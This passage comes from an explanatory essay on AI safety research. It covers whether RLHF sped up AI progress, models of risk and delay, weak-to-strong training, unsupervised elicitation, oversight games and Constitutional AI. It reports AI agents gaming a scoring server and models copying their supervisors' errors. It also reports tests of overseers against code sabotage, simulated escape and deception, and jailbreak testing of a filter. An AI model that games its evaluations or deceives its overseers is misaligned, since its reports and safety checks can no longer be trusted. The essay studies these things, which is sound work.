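This last premise conflicts with the first, because if someone else would soon have built RLHF, they would also have provided the foundation for later methods. Christiano replies that doing it early let people start on the next step sooner. He concedes that the next step mostly didn't work on models of GPT-3's size. He had expected debate and related methods to give interesting results on a model smaller than GPT-3, and says he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. The argument against the work's impact that he finds most compelling is that safety researchers could have waited and worked on something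 else.

Christiano wants each RLHF project to come with an argument that it addresses an important failure, such as a model that has information but doesn't report it to people. He doesn't think work on RLHF is automatically alignment work.

### The commercial bottleneck

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He had argued for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models, and he saw ChatGPT as confirmation. He said RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also said that no other capability-focused lab had set up its own RLHF pipeline in the year and a half between the two releases (the gap was closer to two and a half years). He did not count Anthropic because many of its staff came from OpenAI.

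Habryka guessed that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano called this totally unreasonable. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had trained it as a conversational assistant and made it easy for many people to use, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He also objected that if every important event were credited with this much investment, the total would be far more than the actual investment.

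Some of the disagreement was over what counts as AI investment. Habryka counted all of it, including spending inside large technology companies, and put the 2023 total at $200 billion to $500 billion. He attributed half of the yearly variation to products taking off, which left $50 billion to $125 billion, and $10 billion is 8% to 20% of that. On this broad definition, Christiano was probably happy to accept an increase of 2% to 5%. He also corrected his own point about adding up credit. Because the variances of independent events add, rather than the effects themselves, a hundred such events that each move investment by $10 billion produce a typical swing of only $100 billion.

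Another commenter noted that the counterfactual effects of several causes can add up to more than the total effect. If a company could not have existed without both of its founders, each founder's counterfactual effect is the whole company. So even if OpenAI's leadership or Microsoft's money was necessary, RLHF may have been necessary too.

They then estimated how much sooner AGI would arrive because of the ChatGPT release as a whole. Christiano guessed 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the money ChatGPT drew in would go more directly towards AGI and because he included the small chance that the release had transformed competition between companies. He was also worried about Google and Microsoft joining the race, which an estimate in weeks doesn't fully capture.

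Christiano later gave a separate, much smaller estimate for his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI. He guessed that it had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. This isn't directly comparable to Habryka's figure of weeks, though people sometimes compare the two, because Habryka's figure was for a product launch rather than one person's work.

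### What later events settled

ChatGPT was at least as big as Habryka expected. In early 2023, when analysts called it the fastest-growing consumer product in history, he raised his estimate of its impact by half, though he didn't give the new estimate in weeks. ChatGPT's success doesn't show how much RLHF contributed to it.

Christiano had predicted that public awareness would have caught up anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If he was right, ChatGPT brought the surge of attention forward by no more than that, and AGI by less, since money and attention only partly determine when AGI arrives. This is consistent with his own estimate and makes the top of Habryka's range look high. But GPT-4 was also trained with RLHF, so without RLHF the surge might have come later.

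Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, can't settle whether the alternatives to RLHF were good enough to sell, because it is a single, poorly documented product. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. It behaved so badly in public that Habryka called it "economically unviable" and took this as evidence that the alternatives weren't good enough. Others in the discussion thought Microsoft had trained it poorly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not.

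Two OpenAI models from 2022 make a better comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers human reviewers had rated highest, and trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting a real but modest improvement from the first to the second. A commenter who used the models most days found a larger jump between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, though both newer models also had a better underlying model than GPT-3, so the training method may not explain all of that jump. The comparison suggests that reinforcement learning improved ordinary quality less than Habryka thought, but it may have mattered more for avoiding terrible answers, which companies fear most. The simpler method also used human ratings, so the evidence is consistent with a commercial bottleneck in finding some way to train on ratings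 rather than in the particular algorithm.

It is still unclear whether other laboratories would have developed RLHF on their own. Habryka overlooked DeepMind, which presented Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, so DeepMind evidently didn't need ChatGPT's success to try the method. But OpenAI had already published its own results, and according to Christiano, Geoffrey Irving had started OpenAI's larger team for this work on language models and then left for DeepMind. Sparrow therefore doesn't show what DeepMind would have done without OpenAI. The overhang is even harder to test, because nobody can observe the AI investment boom that would have happened without RLHF.

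People inside the industry value time differently than they did in 2018. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing capability progress so that risk prevention can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a six-week delay to one Anthropic training run "very substantial". He was thinking of leads over competitors rather than the date of AGI, but the remark gives a sense of scale for an argument over whether ChatGPT brought AGI one week closer or sixteen.

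### A break-even calculation

A rough formula shows which of these disagreements matter:

net effect = (safety progress added × share not otherwise done) − (weeks of acceleration × share not otherwise caused × safety progress the field makes per week)

To illustrate with made-up numbers, let one unit be the safety progress the whole field made in an average week of 2018. Suppose early RLHF work added 30 units, and others would have done two-thirds of it in time to be useful. That leaves a benefit of 10 units.

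Habryka's and Christiano's estimates of the ChatGPT release's effect already compare it with a world without the release. The second share used to calculate the downside therefore only needs to cover how much of that effect depended on RLHF. Habryka said at least half did. Christiano thought a version without RLHF would have had a very similar effect, and 10% stands in for his view here.

| | Christiano's figures | Habryka's figures |
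|---|---|---|
| Weeks of acceleration from ChatGPT | 1 to 4 | 8 to 16 |
| Share that depended on RLHF | 10% (assumed) | 50% |
| Weeks charged to RLHF | 0.1 to 0.4 | 4 to 8 |
| Net effect if a lost week costs 1 unit | +9.9 to +9.6 | +6 to +2 |
| Net effect if a lost week costs 10 units | +9 to +6 | −30 to −70 |

With Christiano's figures, RLHF does more good than harm either way, and a lost week would have to do at least 25 units of harm to change that. His separate estimate for his own work, read as three days, also comes to about 0.4 weeks, though he could take credit for only part of the 10 units of benefit. With Habryka's figures, RLHF breaks even when a lost week does between 1.25 and 2.5 units of harm. So Habryka's estimate of the acceleration makes RLHF harmful on balance only if the lost weeks were each worth clearly more than a week of 2018.

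The harm from speeding up AI by a week depends on which week of safety research is lost. Christiano says that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week did not do major harm, because so little work on reducing AI risk was happening per week in 2018. This makes sense if safety research grows in response to AI itself. Every later stage, including the safety response, then starts a week earlier, so the lost week is an early, unproductive one. But if safety progress depends on elapsed time, because people need years to train or to develop an idea, the field reaches the dangerous stage with a week less preparation. The lost week is then effectively a late one, when there are more researchers and better tools. The truth is probably a mixture, so the harm from a lost week is uncertain by a large factor.

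By the same formula, "someone else would have done it" is a weaker defence than it sounds. If others would have produced the same share of the benefit as of the harm, the project's net effect is smaller but keeps its sign. The defence can justify a harmful project only if others would have caused the acceleration anyway but would not have done the safety work. That can happen, since companies have a commercial reason to do the profitable part. For RLHF, though, the safety benefit was largely a head start on methods that didn't work until models were bigger.

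Soares would object to adding up units at all. If alignment depends on theoretical work that must be done in sequence, RLHF contributes nothing to that work, and any acceleration is a loss because it leaves less time for it.

### Two models of what time buys

Two economic models from autumn 2026 put a price on lost time in terms of risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes a laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Two kinds of danger add up along the way. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given capability in operation, and it accumulates every month. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It accumulates with each advance, however long the advance takes. Safety knowledge, S, scales both down:

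hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of capability × units gained per month) × e^(−S)

If a laboratory takes twice as long over the same advance, total step hazard stays the same and total state hazard doubles, before counting the effect of anything it learns in the extra time. Slowing down helps only if safety research during that time raises S enough to outweigh the longer exposure. Delay can therefore be harmful in this model, which simpler arguments for slowing down tend to miss.

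Gan takes the starting numbers from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Strict limits on risk lower that chance to about 40%. Gan treats those limits as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research must be for the pause to have that effect. Each month of research at the usual level would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard, so twelve months would leave about 36% of it. Total hazard would fall from 1.39 to 0.49, and waiting would add back about 0.02. The resulting total of 0.51 corresponds to a 40% chance of catastrophe.

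On the same assumptions, one extra week of safety research at the start of the 18 months would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 74.3%, which is a lot for one week. But the 8.3% figure behind this estimate was chosen to match somebody's guess about a pause, and Gan writes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces hazard. The baseline also assumes that safety knowledge works fully on every later, stronger model, which people who expect most useful safety work to come late would doubt.

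Gan shows how much depends on this unknown by asking whether a regulator could promise to limit both monthly risk and delay. In the example, the final model's hazard must be about 57 times lower than it would be without safety knowledge. Reaching that level takes 17.2 months even if all computing power goes to safety, and the delay limit allows 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the fitted value, no policy can meet both limits. At 0.69 times the fitted value, one policy works. The laboratory spends a year entirely on safety, then follows its original development path a year late, with a catastrophe risk of 8%.

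Some people who want a slowdown expect safety research to be much less productive than that. Eli Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), thinks making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI helping.

The second model concerns where extra computing power for safety should come from. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan finds that taking it from customers, and using more of it early, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a more optimistic starting assumption. Customers lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the 18 months. This doesn't delay any capabilities, but a laboratory would have to change its priorities to do it. Gan cites figures from Anthropic that put safety's share of research computing power at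 about 6% in one week of 2026.

Halving capability research's share of computing power would delay the end of the 18 months by only 4.1 months, because Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of computing power and that total computing power keeps doubling every six months. The same assumptions allow a rough check on the ChatGPT dispute. Increasing capability research's computing power by 2% to 5%, the range Christiano accepted for investment, would bring the end forward by half a week to a little over a week. That result is closer to Christiano's estimate than to Habryka's, but the calculation leaves out Habryka's main concern, that ChatGPT drew more companies into the race.

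Gan also tests what happens if a regulator has to fix the split before knowing how well safety research works. Among the options tested, committing early does little harm unless safety research also advances capability. In that case, the regulator can no longer tell in advance which splits are acceptable, because part of the safety budget also speeds up progress.

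## Weak-to-strong training: what the score shows

Weak-to-strong training is safety research that might also speed up capability progress, because researchers measure its success by higher scores on ordinary tasks. A strong model trained on a weaker model's flawed labels often becomes more accurate than the weaker model. That would help people supervise models more capable than themselves, as well as any company with many cheap, unreliable labels.

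### The experiment

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) describes the method, in which a small model takes the place of the human supervisor. Each experiment has three steps.

1. **Train the weak supervisor.** A small pretrained model learns a task from correct labels, then labels new examples, getting some of them wrong.
2. **Train the student.** A much larger pretrained model learns from the small model's labels and never sees the correct ones.
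3. **Train a ceiling.** Another copy of the large model learns from correct labels, which gives an estimate of how well it could do with perfect supervision.

All three then answer test questions with known answers. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

A student scores 0 if it is no better than its supervisor and 1 if it matches the ceiling. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment on 15 language tasks with 12 pairs of small open models. On average, the supervisors got 79.2% of answers right, the students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%. The PGR of these averages is 3.3 / 7.1, or about 0.46. Before training, the students got 75.1% right, less than their supervisors,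 which had already been trained on the task.

Because PGR is a ratio, it doesn't show the size of the gain. A score of 0.46 could mean a gain of half a point of accuracy or twenty points. When the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small, a few lucky answers can change the score a lot.

### Results by task

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which was pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by margins that varied widely.

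The best results came from 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language, on topics such as ethics, common sense and whether a review is positive. When a model about as able as 2019's GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half of the gap. Larger students recovered more.

In chess, the models had to find the best move in a puzzle. PGR was above 40% for some pairs of supervisor and student that were close in size, but near zero with the smallest supervisors. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student got stronger. Burns and colleagues got better results by training in stages, with each model supervising a slightly larger one. This method helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

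In reward modelling, the RLHF step that trains a model to predict which of two answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. First training the student on the conversations without their ratings raised recovery by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research, and they described their own methods as proofs of concept that nobody should deploy yet.

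Their most successful change was a confidence loss, an extra term in training that rewards the student for being sure of its predictions. Suppose the weak label for a statement is "false" but the student gives a 90% chance that the statement is true. Ordinary training pulls the student towards "false", and the extra term pulls it back towards "true". On the language tasks, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small. This makes sense, because it can help only if the student's confident answers are usually right.

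### Elicitation

A student model can outperform the teacher it is trained to copy. Burns and colleagues attribute this to elicitation, which means getting a model to use what it already knows. The teacher's labels only have to indicate which of the student's abilities the task requires, and labels that are right 80% of the time may do this almost as well as perfect ones.

Burns and colleagues found some support for this. On many of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as after full training on correct labels. Five examples can't teach a model much about ethics or sentiment, so the models must already have had most of that knowledge.

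Students also seem to learn from their supervisors. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, students correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, which they could only have done with their own knowledge. They also correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Some of these correct answers may be luck, since a second run of training on correct labels would also fix a few of the ceiling model's mistakes. Goel and colleagues estimate that accuracy would reach 89.2% if supervisor and student could pool everything they know. Measured against that higher ceiling, the same students have a PGR of 0.33 instead of 0.46.

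### Two readings of the same number

On the capability reading, PGR measures how much accuracy a developer can get out of poor labels. Every developer has poor labels, and good ones are expensive. The formula has no term for safety, so a gain on chess puzzles counts as much as a gain on questions about ethics. Burns and colleagues list as an advantage that success would be "practically useful" before superhuman models exist, because it would make today's models more convenient to align. In the conference version of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), they add that some of their techniques may be general advances in machine learning, and that people can use alignment techniques to give models harmful values.

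Better elicitation can have the same practical effects as new capability, so it is not much of a defence to say that elicitation creates none. That claim is true by definition if capability means what a model can do when it is trying, but customers and laboratories that use models for research pay for what a model actually does. If a model has a dangerous ability that nobody knows how to bring out, a better elicitation method brings the danger closer just as new training would.

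On the safety reading, PGR measures whether a model avoids repeating its supervisor's errors. A student that copies every label scores 0, no matter how capable it is. To score above 0, it has to disagree with its supervisor and be right in most of those disagreements. A method that reliably did this for reward models or safety classifiers would let developers train on human judgments without passing on human blind spots. Most early tests used simple classification tasks, but *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* reports that students also beat their supervisors on tasks closer to that goal.

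Burns and colleagues found that their students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so the students must have picked up some of the mistakes. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. Stopping at peak accuracy would have added about 15 points of PGR on the language tasks, but finding that peak requires the correct answers. With unlimited data, a student trained this way should end up copying its supervisor perfectly, for a PGR of zero. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, and the confidence loss reduced copying further.

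It also matters which mistakes the student avoids. A student can easily outperform a supervisor that mislabels one question in five at random, because those mistakes follow no pattern and mostly cancel out. But if the supervisor mislabels every question on one topic, it teaches the student to make the same mistake consistently. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyzes a simple kind of model mathematically and finds that the student can filter out the supervisor's noise, but the supervisor's systematic blind spots limit how good the student can get. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) similarly argues that a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so a supervisor's accuracy doesn't show how useful its labels are.

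The human errors that worry safety researchers are mostly systematic, such as shared misconceptions or a tendency to favor confident writing. A high PGR supports calling the result safety progress only if the supervisor made errors of this kind and the student could easily have learned to copy them. In early experiments, Burns and colleagues tested several kinds of artificial error. Students did better when the errors were hard to imitate, though the confidence loss sometimes helped even when they were easy to imitate.

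### A model that lacks a cue and a model that mimics

Burns and colleagues admit two important differences between their experiments and real supervision of superhuman models. One is that pretraining text probably contained many of the test tasks in some form, written by people who could do them. Knowledge that no one has written down may be harder to elicit. They tested this by having an old image classifier supervise a newer model pretrained without labels, and the newer model still recovered about 40% to 60% of the gap.

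The other difference seems more serious. A strong model has had little incentive in training to learn what mistakes a particular small model makes, but it has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and can predict what people will think. It may therefore be much more likely to copy its supervisor when the supervisor is a person.

Suppose people label 1,000 statements as true or false. They get 800 right, and their 200 mistakes all come from one common misconception. Two strong models learn from these labels, and either would get 950 right if it learned from correct ones.

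The uncued model's training data covers the subject but includes neither the misconception nor anything about what people want from the model. The labels are enough to identify the task as judging whether statements are true. The model gets 935 right, so its PGR is (93.5 − 80) / (95 − 80), or 0.9.

The mimic has the same knowledge of the subject, but it can also predict what its supervisors believe. Giving the true answer matches 800 of its 1,000 labels, while giving the answer its supervisors believe matches all of them. Training rewards matches, so the mimic learns to give the supervisors' answer, repeats the misconception and scores 0.

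A score of 0.9 on the uncued model shows only that a method can supply a missing cue. The mimic has a different problem, which is that predicting what people believe explains its labels better than the truth does. A method can be excellent at supplying cues without correcting this. The confidence loss might even make the mimic worse by making it more confident in its predictions about what people believe.

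PGR would expose this mimic, because someone has the correct answers, but not a subtler one. Suppose the 200 mistakes were slips by hurried raters that a careful check would have corrected. "Say what is true" and "say what people would believe after a careful check" then match the same 800 labels, so training on them doesn't favor the truth. A model that learned either rule could score 0.9. The two models differ only on questions that people get wrong even after checking carefully, and nobody can put those in a test because nobody has the answers.

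Researchers can partly test whether a strong model mimics its human supervisors by using supervisors who make human mistakes on questions that experts can settle. Burns and colleagues suggest having children of about eight or nine supervise strong models. This would detect a model that mimics children but not one that mimics experts.

### Dropping the supervisor

If human labels can lead a strong model towards human mistakes, one response is to use no labels at all. This is called unsupervised elicitation. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, describe a method that searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the model itself. The score for a set of labels is roughly

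score = α × (how well the model can predict each label from the others) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. They illustrate it with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Exactly one claim in each pair can be true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Approving of honesty and of cheating makes a poor fit, because either label makes the other harder to predict. Of the two sets that hang together, the model finds the one that favours honesty and correct code more likely, given what it has learned about the word "harmless".

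Real datasets have thousands of items, so the method starts with about eight random labels and then adds or revises one at a time. It fixes any contradiction that a new label causes, keeps every change that improves the score, and occasionally keeps one that doesn't, to avoid getting stuck.

The results were so good that Wen, Ankner and colleagues at first suspected they had accidentally trained on the correct answers. For checking solutions to maths problems, the method reached 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for training on correct labels. For spotting common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. For choosing the more helpful and harmless of two answers, the method reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for training on crowdworkers' labels. They also tested a task that models do much better than people, guessing which of two blog posts was written by a man. People were right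 about 60% of the time, and the model reached about 80% without any labels.

They then trained a reward model this way from Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and used it to train a chat assistant. On average, this assistant was about as good as one trained using Anthropic's production human labels. It was better at chat and safety and worse at maths and code. Another Anthropic reward model scored both assistants, so the comparison shows how well the new one met Anthropic's existing standard, including on safety, but not how it would behave where that standard is wrong.

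The capability reading is most plausible here, because a company could use the method to replace labels it now pays for. The gender task is also evidence for the safety reading, because the model went well beyond what its human supervisors could have taught it.

The method fails when the model has no reason to consider the intended concept. In one test, Wen, Ankner and colleagues defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, and the model did no better than guessing. This fits the theoretical conclusion in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) that such methods succeed when the pretrained model already approximates the data well. So people still have to choose the principles and check how the model interprets them, as Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledge.

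It is worse if the model finds the wrong concept. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets in which something other than truth stands out. They took maths problems with one right and one wrong solution and added a note that some character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution instead mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense mostly lowered it by less than 2.

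They also gave models political statements and asked whether each was factually correct. Almost every method produced labels that followed the statement's political leaning more closely than its accuracy. Even without human labels to copy, the models relied on who agreed with a claim or which side it came from. Removing the supervisor therefore doesn't stop a model from imitating what people believe, because it can learn those beliefs from pretraining alone.

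Two further tests resemble real oversight more closely. Most computer commands an overseer sees will be harmless, so Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on data that was at least 99% safe and tested how well they picked out malicious commands. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1, no method got above 0.75 except one trained on a separate, easier labelled task, which reached 0.87 with the larger of two models. In the second test, the methods' confidence was about as high on political value judgements, which have no agreed answer, as on arithmetic. Combining several methods helped somewhat but not reliably.

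Canavan and colleagues point out that weak-to-strong methods, which they did not test, use confidence losses similar to some of the techniques they did test. They mainly warn that failures can go unnoticed. If a company used unsupervised elicitation to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice, it would have no correct labels to check whether the detector had learned something else.

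### Nine agents and a score of 0.97

The highest weak-to-strong score discussed here comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better training methods. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small open models from Alibaba. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. This resembles the reward-modelling task on which Burns and colleagues had recovered about 10% of the gap.

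Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods to set a human baseline, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments, sharing findings on a forum and sending predictions to a server that returned a PGR. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

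The comparison somewhat favors the agents. The people tuned known methods for a total of perhaps 110 working hours, while the agents could invent new ones and had about seven times as long. The agents could also request scores as often as they liked, so the nominal test set worked more like practice material, and they gamed the scoring in ways the researchers had not predicted. Even so, going from 0.23 to 0.97 is a large improvement. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, agents without assigned starting directions still reached almost three times the human score.

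Many of the successful methods rely heavily on the student's own judgement. One that reached 0.93 finds a pattern inside the strong model that separates true from false without using labels, and gives more weight to examples where this pattern agrees with the weak supervisor. It then adjusts the student to be confident and consistent, so that its preference between two answers stays the same when their order is swapped. This is close to unsupervised elicitation with a hint from the weak supervisor.

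The researchers then took two methods the agents had found on the chat task and tried them elsewhere, allowing changes to settings but not to the methods.

| Test | Best method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | PGR 0.94 | PGR 0.75 |
| Checking code | PGR 0.47 | Worse than the weak supervisor |

The score of 0.47 on code was still about twice the human baseline. The second method failed on code because it relies on what the strong model can do before any training, and this model started out much worse at judging code than maths.

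Finally, the researchers used Anthropic's production training system to test one method on Claude Sonnet 4, training it to predict which answers people found more helpful. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, combines that estimate with the strong model's own prediction, and trains on the corrected labels. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's shorter account describes this as the agents' most effective method, but its PGR in the full study was 0.78, well below the record, so the best method may never have been tested on the production system.

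Wen, Qiu and colleagues think the methods failed because the strong model's own preferences were too weak to correct the labels. They had measured those preferences crudely, by making the model pick A or B with a single token. Letting it reason first might have worked better, so this one failure is weak evidence that the methods can't transfer.

Because the transfer failed, this study has probably done little to speed up capability progress so far. Its methods are public, but the only one known to have reached production didn't improve the product. Success would have given Anthropic a better model of what customers find helpful, so the production test measured commercial value at least as much as safety.

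It weakens the safety reading more. The agents scored 0.97 by finding methods that worked for one pair of small models on one kind of data, which doesn't show that weak supervision is nearly solved. The methods worked best when the student already had a clear opinion and needed only a cue, as the uncued model does. They stopped working when the opinion was faint or the student was bad at the task, and a strong model's opinions might well be faint on questions beyond human judgement.

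Anthropic also noticed the failure only because it had a held-out evaluation. Commercial users will often have one too, and can drop a method that doesn't work. Someone using the same method to supervise work that nobody can check would see a confident student model but couldn't tell whether it was right. Poor transfer therefore limits the method's commercial value, but it could leave a safety team falsely confident.

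### When models make the same mistakes

A student can correct its supervisor only if the two make different mistakes. Goel and colleagues measured how often models err together, adjusting for each model's accuracy. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results would match on 82%. If their results match on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model chooses and how confident it is.

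Across the weak-to-strong experiments, students gained more when they differed more from their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, though it shrank to −0.35 after adjustment for the difference in accuracy between student and supervisor. Among 130 models compared on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions, the more accurate ones tended to make more similar mistakes.

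If that trend continues, weak-to-strong training will yield less as models improve, which is bad for capability and worse for safety. When supervisor and student share a mistake, the wrong label matches the student's own answer, and a confidence loss makes the student more confident in it. An AI judge with the same blind spot will miss the mistake too. Goel and colleagues found that judges already favour models similar to themselves. One Qwen model, acting as judge, marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate in multiple-choice tests, at 51% against 41%.

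This evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions and models available by early 2025. Nobody can yet make two models less alike without also changing how capable they are, so it is hard to test whether similarity itself causes the smaller gains.

### How the gap between overseer and model matters

PGR is measured on one pair of models at a time, but safety depends on what happens as the gap between student and supervisor grows. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) describes part of the plan as tracking whether these techniques fail as capabilities increase.

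*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied this with games in which a weaker overseer tries to catch or stop a stronger opponent's misbehavior. It measured general ability using Elo ratings, a system from chess, taken from a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. A model with a 400-point lead should win about 10 votes out of 11. The study also measured skill at each game and estimated how that skill rises with general ability.

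They estimated that, with a 400-point gap, the overseer would succeed 13.5% of the time in Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden killer), 10.0% at spotting sabotage in computer code, and 9.4% at preventing a simulated AI escape. In a debate between two models, the overseer would pick the right side 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The games also differed in which side benefited from greater ability. More capable judges did better in debates on one of the main test sets, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In the code game, ability helped the saboteur more than the overseer, although more capable saboteurs mainly produced more sabotage that worked, rather than hiding it better.

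The estimates already allow for splitting a large gap into smaller ones, in which each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger model that then becomes the next overseer. Burns and colleagues used a similar idea when they trained chess models in stages. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages that each work 90% of the time all succeed only about 73% of the time. Extra stages are worth it when they make each gap much easier. Engels and colleagues found that a single step works best in games that favour the stronger side.

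Unlike PGR, these games measure what happens when the stronger model is trying to win. In weak-to-strong training, the student may copy its supervisor's errors, but it isn't asked to deceive anyone. The percentages are rough because Engels and colleagues prompted their models to act as opponents rather than training them to deceive, and calculated the results for several stages from games with only one stage. A model that had learned to deceive its overseers during training might be better at it than one following a prompt.

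## Replacing the human judge: AI feedback, critics, step checking and self-training

Weak-to-strong training keeps a flawed judge and relies on the student model not to copy the judge's mistakes. Developers can also change the judge. A model can judge answers against written principles, point out mistakes to a human rater, grade each step of an argument, or grade its own answers. For some tasks, an ordinary program can check the answers.

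These substitutes reward different things. A unit test rewards code that passes, whether or not anyone else can read it or it also does something its user would object to. Training on a signal that follows what people want could make a model safer, whereas training on task success alone makes it more capable, and any safety has to come from elsewhere. It also matters which decisions people still make, since they keep some role in all of these methods.

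### Written principles applied by a model

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human ratings of harmlessness with ratings from a model guided by 16 written principles. They started with a model that people had trained only to be helpful, which therefore also helped with harmful requests.

In the first stage, the model corrects its own answers. In one example, the prompt is a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. Bai and colleagues then have the model list what is harmful about its answer and write a new one, which advises against this and mentions legal trouble. They repeat the process with randomly chosen principles and train a fresh pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

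In the second stage, the new model writes two answers to each prompt. A feedback model compares them using a principle, such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". If it gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, the training label is 70%. The rest works like RLHF, with a reward model trained on 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. According to the paper's abstract, the principles are the only human oversight, but this is true only for harmlessness.

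Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human harmlessness ratings. It also almost never gave evasive answers. But the comparison was biased towards the new method. The human ratings came from an earlier period, when raters' instructions probably encouraged evasive answers. For the new tests, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained their objections, so the older model was marked down for evasiveness that its training had rewarded. A fairer test would have needed new human ratings collected under the new instructions, but avoiding that expense was one reason for developing the method.

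The feedback model's ratings also stop matching what people want if training goes on too long. Overtrained models scolded users or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most answers about harmful topics.

Constitutional AI advanced both safety and capability. It reduced harmful answers and gave developers a more useful product and a cheap way to change a model's behaviour. It offers much less protection against a model that deceives its overseers, because the feedback model evaluates only the text of the answers. Bai and colleagues warn that automating supervision could obscure how decisions are made.

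Other developers use AI feedback for commercial quality as well as for safety. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared. In Constitutional AI, people still rated helpfulness.

DeepSeek also has a model apply written standards in its chatbot service. A keyword list flags risky conversations, and a model then checks them against 11 standards. The company tested this filter with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The filter cut R1's rate of unsafe answers from 85.9% to 4.3%, and the system rejected 87.3% of the prompts. One standard requires answers to follow local policies, and another forbids explaining how to bypass network restrictions. Ball and Hackemann worry about censorship because a model that reliably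 applies principles does what the people who wrote them want.

### A model that finds flaws for a human judge

With critique models, a person still makes the final judgment. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to comment on mistakes in code written by ChatGPT.

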